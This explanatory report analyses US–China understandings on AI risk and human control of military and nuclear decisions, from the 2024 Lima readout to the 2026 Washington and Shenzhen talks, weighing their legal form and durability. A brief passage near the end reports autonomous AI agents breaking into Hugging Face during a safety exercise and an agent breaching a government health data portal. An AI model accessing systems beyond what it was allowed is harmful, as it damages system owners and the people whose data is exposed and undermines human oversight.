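# Agreements between two governments on AI risk and human control: what they commit to and how long they last

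## Kinds of agreement between governments and what it means for one to last

Since 2023, pairs of governments, especially the United States and China, have announced understandings about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and keeping people in charge of military decisions. An understanding here means any public record that two governments agree on something, whether or not it is legally binding. Most of these understandings create no legal duty.

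In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Eight days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The American presidency had changed hands between the two announcements. Whether the 2024 promise lasted through that change depends on what kind of promise it was and what counts as lasting.

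### From readout to treaty

Governments record their agreements in forms that range from very loose to legally binding. The rules below on who can end each form are American, though any government can withdraw from a non-binding text.

The loosest written form is the readout, one government's summary of a meeting. The other government need not have approved it, and may publish a summary that uses different words or omits the point. The White House announcement of November 2024 is a readout. A readout has no terms to end, so a later government can just stop repeating it. The 2024 readout is now on an archive site, under a banner that describes the material as "frozen in time". Archiving a departed administration's web pages is routine and does not mean the statement was repudiated, but nothing required the next president to republish it.

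A readout sometimes has a firmer agreement behind it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi concluded an agreement on cybersecurity, which the White House announced in a fact sheet and China in a readout of Xi's visit. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a study of more than three thousand American documents, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) judge that the two announcements were probably based on a formal agreement that neither government had disclosed. Bessent's interview ranks below even a readout because it is an oral report of what two leaders said. Bradley and colleagues left oral agreements out of their databases because they considered them less significant.

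In a joint statement, both governments issue the same text after a meeting, setting out what they agreed, what they plan to do next or what views they share. The main advantage over a readout is that neither can later dispute the wording, though either can drop the statement at any time without notice. The language of a joint statement is a poor guide to its strength. Of the more than eight hundred that Bradley and colleagues collected from the White House and the State Department, 84 per cent used "will" and 46 per cent "agreement", words that the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid in non-binding texts. Some joint statements nevertheless last. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the first of three US–China communiqués, the two countries pledged to respect each other's sovereignty and settle disputes peacefully. The White House readout of 2024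 still named the three communiqués among the guides to American policy on Taiwan.

Joint statements often contain political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not legally binding. Governments also write such promises into separate documents with numbered articles, a starting date and sometimes a procedure for disputes. These documents look much like treaties and differ mainly in what the parties intend, so governments word them carefully. The *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recommends "should" or "intend to" over "shall", and "participants" over "parties". It also warns that the title "Memorandum of Understanding" does not settle whether a document is binding, because the United States has signed some memoranda that it considers binding. Even close allies can disagree about a document's status. Bradley and colleagues recount that in the 1990s the United States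 held certain defence memoranda to be binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom considered the same documents political commitments. Iran insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal was binding, and the United States denied it.

A president can end a political commitment alone and at once. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report by the research service that advises the US Congress, states that a president may withdraw without Congress any promise he may make without it. No court can enforce the promise, international law sets no notice period, and officials often expect leaving to harm their reputation less than breaking a binding text would. Presidents like this form of agreement for much the same reasons, since it needs no vote and can cover practically any topic.

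The weakness matters less where both governments already want the same thing and only need to say so. Human control over nuclear weapons may be such a case, if neither government wants to let a machine decide whether to use them. Conventional weapons fit this description less well, because a side that removes human control from them may be able to act faster.

An executive agreement, unlike a political commitment, does bind the United States in international law, though the president concludes it without the Senate vote that a treaty requires. More than 90 per cent of binding US agreements take this form, by the estimates that Mulligan cites. Who can end one depends on where the president's authority came from:

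- If he relied on his own constitutional powers, he can end it alone.
- If he relied on an earlier treaty, the Senate may have attached conditions to its consent to that treaty, including a condition on how he ends agreements made under it.
- If Congress authorised the agreement, the statute may set conditions. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice. Congress can also order an exit, as it did in 1986, when it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and told the Secretary of State to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa.

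When a statute does not address withdrawal, government lawyers hold that the president may withdraw from an agreement alone, but some scholars dispute this for trade agreements. Under international law, a state that wants to leave must follow the agreement's terms or the general rules on withdrawal. If it breaks the agreement instead, the other side may claim reparations or take countermeasures.

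A US president has less freedom to make promises about weapons. A US statute generally bars the government from binding the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or further legislation. It is debatable whether a duty to keep a person involved in a decision counts as such a limit, but a ban on a whole class of autonomous weapons more clearly would.

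In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present and then ratification by the president, while international lawyers use the word for any binding agreement between states. Few agreements now go through the American process. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and Barack Obama's sent about five. Obama's Secretary of State, John Kerry, told Congress that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

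In American practice, a treaty is easier to leave than to make. The Constitution says how to conclude a treaty but not how to leave one. According to Mulligan, Congress ended the first treaties itself, through a 1798 statute directed at France. Congress and the president shared the power through the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth presidents came to act alone. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before a president left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly observation planes over one another's territory. Their opinion is binding only within the executive branch.

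A binding agreement gives less protection against a new president than its formality suggests, but it does give the other government a legal claim and, often, a notice period. A Senate vote also shows a foreign government that support extends beyond one administration. Bradley and colleagues found that American officials tend to prefer binding agreements when they want to be sure that the other country will keep its commitments.

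### What human control means

Human control is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision. People disagree about how much time and information the person must have, and how much power to refuse, and this disagreement is the main difficulty.

In one hypothetical case, an officer receives radar tracks, intelligence reports and an AI system's assessment of a target. She asks what the assessment is based on, requests a second source, and after an hour decides against a strike. In another, an officer's screen shows one target at a time, each with a recommendation and a button. He has twenty seconds for each, or 180 an hour, and sees only what the software displays. Both officers took part in a military decision, but only the first clearly made one. The second may catch a gross mistake, such as a hospital marked as a depot, but his approval of most targets is little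 more than a formality.

But the time available does not by itself determine whether a person is in control. A ship's crew under missile attack has only seconds, whether a person or a machine decides. If the crew set the system's limits in advance and knows its faults, it may exercise more control through those limits than through any button. An officer with a whole day to think has little control if all her information comes from the same software, or if her superiors punish refusals. A better test is whether the person could have refused and would have had grounds to. In 2024 the two leaders affirmed human control over a decision, whereas in 2026 Bessent spoke of humans being involved, a standard that the officer with the button would meet.

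The 2024 announcement concerned nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and equipment through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons). This system runs from the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, through the links that carry the warning to a leader, to the codes crews use to check that an order is genuine. AI could be used at any of these points, so a leader could keep the final decision while software influences the information she bases it on.

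### Four tests of durability

Lawyers have long asked whether a promise outlives the person who made it. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Bradley and colleagues cite, distinguished "personal" treaties, which expire with the ruler who makes them, from "real" ones, which bind the state. American agreements of the early twentieth century included both kinds. Robert Lansing, Woodrow Wilson's Secretary of State, told senators that his 1917 agreement with Japan over China declared American policy only for as long as the president and the State Department wished to continue it. William Howard Taft, as Theodore Roosevelt's Secretary of War, made an arrangement on jurisdiction in the cities at either end of the Panama Canal. He described it as revocable at will, but later administrations continued to observe it.

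Legal form does not explain a difference like that. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2017; first printed in 2005) points out that agreements differ in whether they bind, how much change they demand and whether they provide for any monitoring. A binding agreement may require no change in what governments do. Durability therefore needs its own measure, which is how far an understanding survives after circumstances or leaders change. There are four tests: whether later leaders repeat its words, whether the meetings continue, whether national rules change to reflect it, and whether anyone can observe compliance.

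Repeating a promise is easy, so repetition is only weak evidence that the promise will last, but it is some evidence. Mulligan records that in 1969 a Senate committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents made one non-binding declaration after another until the country felt as bound in honour as if it had signed a treaty. The senators thought this a danger, but it is mildly encouraging for someone who hopes that a promise of human control will last.

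Meetings take more of officials' time, and a government can cancel them to show displeasure. They also lapse easily. In its 2024 readout, for example, the White House welcomed the resumption of high-level military talks between the two countries over the previous year. Officials who keep meeting can clear up misreadings, though a dialogue may also run for years and produce nothing.

A promise depends less on the leader who made it once the government writes it into a statute, a regulation or a military manual, because officials then follow the rule itself. Bradley and colleagues give examples from other fields. Congress wrote the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds, into the Clean Diamond Trade Act, and banking regulators base binding rules on the non-binding Basel Accords. Rules that rest on a president's discretion are weaker. Obama carried out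 the American side of the Iran deal by waiving sanctions under powers that Congress had already given him, and the next president had the same discretion. If a country had the rule before it made the promise, however, the rule is evidence of what the country already wanted, and the promise may have added nothing.

Observation differs from the other tests because failing it does not show that anyone has broken a promise, only that outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was kept. This is a serious weakness in a non-binding text because no court enforces it. Compliance depends on self-interest, reciprocity and reputation, and the last two work only if the other side can find out what happened. Human control is hard to observe because what matters is how an officer interacts with a screen.

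An understanding can pass the first test and fail the other three. Suppose the presidents of two invented countries, Norland and Sorland, declare at a summit in 2027 that a human will decide every missile launch from their warships. They set up a working group, which meets once before a quarrel over fishing rights ends it. Norland's president loses the next election, and her successor repeats the pledge at his first summit because doing so is easy and leaving it out would make headlines. By 2032 the pledge has appeared in five joint statements, but neither navy has changed its manual. On Norland's frigates the software still launches unless an officer presses a stop key within eight seconds, as it did before 2027. Neither country lets the other see its software, logs or drills, so Sorland's admirals cannot tell whether Norland keeps the promise, and they have left their own ships unchanged.

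## What the American and Chinese texts say about human control

The 2024 Lima meeting produced a written sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published a list of what the two had agreed. The passages on AI provide for talks and a warning line, but they do not require a person to decide anything. The promise reported from Shenzhen in November 2026 seems to cover much more military activity than the Lima promise, but the only direct source for the Shenzhen promise is a television interview.

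### Lima: a sentence about nuclear weapons

Three sentences in the White House readout of the Lima meeting deal with AI. Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries should address the risks of AI systems and make the systems safer. They also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They went less far on military AI in general, stressing that both countries should weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

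The word "maintain" in the nuclear sentence implies that people already control the decision, so neither government had to change anything to comply. The sentence also covers only the last step in nuclear command and control, so an AI program could recommend a launch to a leader without breaching it, as long as the leader remained free to refuse.

The sentence is broader than most accounts of it suggest, because it does not mention AI. Read literally, it would also rule out an automatic trigger made only of sensors and relays.

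The two leaders asked only for prudence with all other weapons. A government could let software choose the targets in an air campaign and claim it had acted prudently, and the readout contains no standard for judging that claim.

According to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (MPR News, 2024), a National Public Radio report, China had never made this statement before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. On that view, the choice of subject makes sense, since nuclear use is the gravest decision either state can make and the agreement probably required no concessions from either side. Biden was about to leave office and wanted the meeting to keep relations stable while Trump took over.

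### Washington: a dialogue and a channel

Late on 25 September 2026, Washington time, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the state visit. According to its passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, and the next exchange would "occur by November 2026". They had also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents.

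China published its own eight-point list the next day, with AI as the seventh point. In the Chinese original, carried in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the two sides agree to establish a China–US artificial intelligence dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The State Council's English version, which ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, has the same content.

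Apart from the name of the technology, the differences are small:

- In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese one the two sides agree to create it.
- The American text has the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text has it "in" November. A meeting in October would have satisfied the first wording and not the second.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because the two sides had already held one. China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) reports that this first AI dialogue took place under their trade talks just before Xi's visit. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed a system for reporting major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. The published texts do not include that threshold and refer only to incidents, without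 defining them.

Neither government's passage on AI mentions human control, though Xi raised it publicly at the White House on 24 September. He called on both countries to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. The agreed list did not closely match either leader's position, since it created new talks but contained no principle for them to apply.

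A foreign journalist raised this difference with the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 28 September, according to etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. The journalist said that China had long favoured a broad programme that included ethical rules and human control, that the United States preferred a narrower one limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, did not dispute this description and replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

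The Chinese list ends with a note that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The note does not mention AI. But if the militaries write down rules for a crisis, that memorandum would be a more natural place for a rule about automated weapons than a dialogue that grew out of trade talks.

### AI or super intelligence

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it.

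The Chinese government kept the old term in its Chinese and English lists, and so did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). When asked about the name, the Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that this answer neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

The dispute over what superintelligence (SI) means hardly matters for a dialogue, because officials on both sides know what they have come to discuss, but it matters for a rule, because someone has to decide which machines the rule covers. Outside the administration, superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. An article by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, contains both senses. In it SI stands for AI in general, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writes of a superintelligence a thousand times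 smarter than people. If a promise about SI covered only machines as capable as the ones Wang describes, it would apply to few weapons now in service, and perhaps to none. Bessent was almost certainly using the administration's broader sense, but a later government that wanted to avoid the promise could cite the narrower one.

The episode also raises doubt about American accounts of what Xi has accepted, because the White House put an agreement in writing and the Chinese government declined to confirm it. Trump's remarks on nuclear arms after Shenzhen raise a similar doubt. He told an interviewer that Xi agreed with him about limiting nuclear weapons, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Yet a commentator in a Global Times (2026) report called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remained so much smaller than the other two. Neither case shows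 that an American official invented anything, since Xi may well have signaled agreement in private to things that his ministries would not put in writing.

### Shenzhen: three wordings in one interview

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent described their agreement to CNBC in three different ways, which The Straits Times quoted:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
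- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "[N]o major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. The phrase "any military decisions" covers small matters as well as large ones, such as which radio signal to jam or which unit gets fuel. Suppose an army's supply software makes ten thousand such decisions a day and an officer spends twenty seconds reviewing each. The reviews would take about 56 hours a day, or the full eight-hour shifts of seven officers. No army is likely to accept that, and it would make nobody safer. It is also unclear what the person who is "involved" contributes if the machine makes the decision.

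The ban on autonomy in "major military actions" is more practical, because it still lets software manage fuel. Its scope depends on the word "major", which Bessent did not define in the remarks that news agencies quoted. One strike on a command post may count as major, while a thousand strikes on single vehicles may not if each is counted separately, even though together they could decide a war.

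The wording about launching an operation is the weakest because it covers only the start. A general who orders a campaign has met the condition, whatever the software does afterwards. It is also hard to think of a government that now starts major operations without a person making the decision, so this wording would probably change nothing.

The news reports described the rule differently. Bloomberg's account, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, opens with a ban on autonomous major actions. Reuters led with human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than anything Bessent said because it includes decisions that people make with a machine's help. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) uses a higher standard in its headline, since being "in charge" requires more than being involved.

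Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents said, because he leads US relations with China and UDN lists him among the officials who joined Trump for the talks. UDN lists ministers and officials for trade, finance and foreign affairs from both sides, but no defence ministers or generals, so it is less likely that anyone at the talks had worked out what the promise would mean for a weapons crew.

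Trump's remarks were more general. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. The day before the press conference, he told NBC that some minimal limits would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. None of these remarks mentions weapons. The White House did not reply to Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, before it published his article.

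Xi made a related but broader statement. According to Xinhua's account, which Global Times (2026) carried on the day of the meeting, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The Chinese embassy in Washington issued the same wording that day, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, so it was on record before Bessent spoke. Taken literally, the statement covers all AI, including military AI. But Xi was urging both countries to do this, not reporting that they had agreed to it, and he did not mention weapons or operations. His statement makes Bessent's report more believable but does not confirm it.

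VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may rely on the software's recommendations unless someone first settles which decisions people must make. Bessent's three wordings do not specify those decisions. The two sides could do so in an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their name for the relationship they want. UDN reported that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up the plan.

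### The declaration with Russia

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint text, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their governments will also hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

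The declaration does not mention AI or human control. Because it deals with nuclear risk, its fourth point was an obvious place to repeat the statement about who decides on nuclear use that the United States and China had already affirmed in Lima. The omission is only weak evidence that the promise had lapsed, because Russia took no part in the Lima meeting and a text by three leaders can contain only what all of them accept.

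The table compares the four understandings. None of them creates a legal duty.

| | Lima, 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Declaration with Russia, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose promise it is | The United States and China | The United States and China | The United States and China | China, Russia and the United States |
| Which decisions it covers | The use of nuclear weapons | None | "Any military decisions" that AI makes, or only "major" actions and operations | None |
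| What the human must do | Keep control of the decision | Nothing | Be "involved" | Nothing |
| Any date | None | Next exchange "by" November (US) or "in" November (China) | None reported | None |
| Any means of checking | None | None | None reported | None |
| Who published it | The United States, in a readout; MPR News reports that China made the statement too | Both, in separate versions | No written statement after the talks, according to VOA | All three, in one text |

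### A missile battery that fires by itself

An automatic air-defence system is a good test of these wordings because there are strong reasons to let it act alone. In a hypothetical case, a battery of interceptor missiles guards an air base. Its radar picks up three objects forty kilometres away, closing at a kilometre a second. The battery cannot stop them once they are within ten kilometres, so the crew has thirty seconds, or ten for each object. The commander has switched the system to automatic, and the software fires at all three and at a slower object nearby, which turns out to be a foreign patrol aircraft with five people on board.

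The Lima sentence does not apply, since nobody decided to use a nuclear weapon. Only the readout's words about prudence are relevant, and the commander could argue that automatic fire was the prudent way to protect the base. If the shooting led to a nuclear crisis, the sentence would still leave the final decision with a leader, but mistaken data from the battery's radar could still reach her.

The Washington texts do not limit when an air-defence battery may fire, but if one fired by mistake, the two governments could discuss it in their dialogue and perhaps use their channel. The government that owned the battery could tell the other that it had not ordered an attack and that the software had made a mistake. It is unclear whether it would have to, because the texts do not define an AI incident, and many air-defence systems follow fixed rules about speed and heading that some engineers would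 not call AI.

Bessent's wordings lead to different conclusions. If humans must take part in "any military decisions", the battery broke the rule four times, unless the commander's choice of automatic mode counts as taking part. If the rule covers only "major military actions", stopping the three missiles was probably allowed, but killing the crew of a foreign aircraft looks major because it might start a war. Nobody could have applied that distinction at the moment of firing, because the software had classified the aircraft as a missile and made all four decisions in the same way, and the error was discovered only afterwards. If the rule covers only the launch of a "major military operation", the battery complied, because an officer had ordered it into position.

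Xi's formula does not settle the matter either. A Chinese or American officer could say that the battery was under human control throughout because the crew could have switched it off, even though it killed five people without anyone choosing to kill them.

### Whether the promise widened or weakened

The record can be read as steady progress. In 2024 the two leaders affirmed human control over nuclear use and asked only for prudence elsewhere. By Bessent's account, two years later they extended a requirement for human involvement to all military affairs, or at least to major military actions. Nuclear use is a major military action, so the new promise would include the old one and extend it to conventional war.

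The problem with this reading is that the standard fell from control to only involvement as the scope grew. Bessent's version is therefore weaker than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, and a government that treated it as a replacement would have given up the standard of control. Nothing in his remarks suggests that he meant to replace the Lima promise, but neither the Washington passages on AI nor the declaration with Russia repeats it.

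The other reading, that a written sentence gave way to an oral report, is right about the evidence but can make Lima sound firmer than it was. The 2024 text was a readout, which bound the next president no more than a television interview does. But its wording was fixed and published on the day of the meeting, so anyone could quote it back to either government. Bessent's remarks exist in three wordings, and a Chinese official who wanted to hold the United States to its word would first have to choose which one to cite. An American official who wanted to hold China to it would have to start with Xi's general formula.

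In Washington and again in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and the embassy put the same wording in writing, so China's public support for the principle has not simply declined. The principle is broader than the sentence on nuclear weapons because it covers every use of AI, but it is much less precise and does not specify what a missile crew should do.

On balance, the evidence for weakening is stronger than the evidence for a gain in scope. The wording clearly became looser. Whether the scope grew depends on whether the two presidents used any of Bessent's phrases, which one they used, and whether Xi meant the same thing by it. This assessment could change if both governments' versions of the action plan included the same sentence naming the decisions that a person must take.

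## What the United States and China did after each announcement

American and Chinese officials are known to have met only twice to discuss the promises their leaders made on AI, once in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and once in New York in September 2026, under Trump. They planned a third meeting for 27 November 2026, but no known report shows that it took place.

### Geneva, Lima and the gap that followed

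Biden and Xi promised talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, and the two leaders affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. No second round of talks is known to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025.

The United States and China held no known official meeting on AI under Trump until September 2026, twenty months into his term. His administration is also not known to have repeated or withdrawn the Lima sentence. This did not breach the promise, which required no meetings. But without meetings, neither government had a regular occasion to ask how the other understood the sentence.

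When the talks resumed, both sides treated them as new. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States had begun "by establishing a new dialogue with China", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, also describes the September meeting as the first AI dialogue. Treating the talks as new suits a president who does not want to credit his predecessor, but it gives officials less reason to return to any issues the Geneva meeting left unresolved.

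### How the talks resumed in 2026

Trump and Xi's May 2026 meeting in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts. It is less clear what they agreed on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington summits, but does not specify which summit produced it. The AI dialogue and the incident channel appear in the texts that followed the Washington summit in September.

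Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the first dialogue in New York shortly before that summit, as part of their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Readers can learn little about the meeting from this wording, because China's commerce ministry used the same three adjectives in November for talks on farm goods, according to *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito.

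According to UDN, the two trade teams agreed in September to create a channel for major incidents and to meet again in the fourth quarter. The summit texts kept both items and narrowed the date to November, so the trade teams had already settled most of what the presidents announced on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, noted that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. They added that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Their article appeared a few hours before the White House fact sheet, which made the plan a joint commitment but left out the details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what each side would tell the other through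 the channel.

China also presented the AI talks as part of its wider plan for relations with the United States. According to Xinhua's Japanese-language report on the Foreign Ministry's 28 September briefing, the spokesman called such contacts part of building "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries.

Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "In command" is a higher standard than "involved", the word he used on television ten days later. The speech was prepared in advance, so he probably chose the phrase with some care.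 But he was describing an exchange of advice about AI in general, which could cover, for instance, who must approve an AI program's access to a bank's network without ever covering weapons.

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times. Trump used his opening remarks to raise farm exports, Iran's nuclear programme and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the two also discussed Taiwan. This left little time for detail, which helps to explain why Trump later said they had not defined the "minimal" limits he favoured.

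At that week's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which both leaders attended, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, but they are compatible if he objects to rules written by many countries and accepts rules agreed between two. In that case the bilateral dialogue suits him better than the United Nations process that China prefers.

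### The November round and the incident channel

The September texts contain only one promise with a date, which is to meet in November. An outsider could check this promise without access to military software or secret orders, but public reports do not settle whether the governments kept it.

Before the summit, VOA reported that the next round of talks would probably take place around the APEC meeting, and Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. But UDN, the only known source for the date, reported a separate meeting on 27 November, again within the trade consultations. It also said that the two teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and the participants. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next. A picture caption in the article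 still described the next round as set for November, which suggests that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen had not counted as that round.

There is no known report of a meeting on 27 November or in the days after it. This is some evidence that the round did not take place, because both governments have reasons to publicise such talks and China has usually done so quickly. Xinhua reported on the New York dialogue within a day or so. The agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the 25th. Still, officials could have postponed the AI round for an ordinary reason, or held it by video without announcing it. A December meeting would miss the date in both texts by only a few weeks, which would matter little if the talks then continued.

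There had also been little visible progress on the incident channel. On 10 November Bessent spoke of it as something the two countries were still establishing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. On 19 November, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reported that the two sides would work out the details in the following days. There is no known announcement that the channel has opened, and no known test or use of it.

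That does not prove the channel failed when somebody needed it. The best-known incidents came before the September agreement. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on models from the American laboratory OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No incident of this kind is publicly known to have spread between American and Chinese systems so far. The governments might also use a working channel without announcing it, since warning about a flaw in one's own software is embarrassing.

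### Chip controls and the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced AI chips. It tightened checks on exports of processors to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers, Bloomberg reported in Mint. Remote access matters because a company that cannot import a chip may still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule while Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was preparing the AI dialogue.

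China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the day the rule was published, a reporter also asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported that spokeswoman Mao Ning said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, but added that the two sides were still in touch about the leaders' meeting. Neither ministry is known to have threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

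A scandal at Nvidia, the company that makes the most sought-after AI chips, added to the tension. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended the Beijing and Washington summits. He resigned in November after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese agent. China called the spying accusations groundless. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that analysts told AFP they did not expect the affair to block the talks. Bessent said Huang's name did not come up in discussions with the Chinese.

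Bessent argued that rivalry over chips would not affect the promise on military AI. He may be right about that narrow promise, because a government can want the fastest computers in the world and still want a person to order an attack, and saying so reveals no secrets. His argument is less convincing for the rest of the dialogue. A laboratory that explains how it tests a model for hacking skills may have to reveal what the model can do, and perhaps which attacks the laboratory cannot yet stop. According to The Straits Times, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Officials who believe this will hesitate to tell China much about testing.

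So far the new rule has limited what the two sides might share, but its effect on whether they meet is less clear. The presidents met three days after the rule appeared, and the agriculture group met the following week. If the AI round did not take place, the rule could be part of the reason, but no official is known to have said so. The AI dialogue has not softened the controls. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none.

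### How the two administrations organised the talks

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was their main commitment on AI. The Biden administration treated it as national security policy, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained it to reporters. The Lima passage on AI had no visible link to trade.

Under Trump, the Treasury leads the AI talks with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, and their agenda covers incident warnings and model testing. Military AI became a public part of the talks only after Shenzhen, when Bessent described what the presidents had agreed. He does not command the forces that would have to carry out the military part of that agreement.

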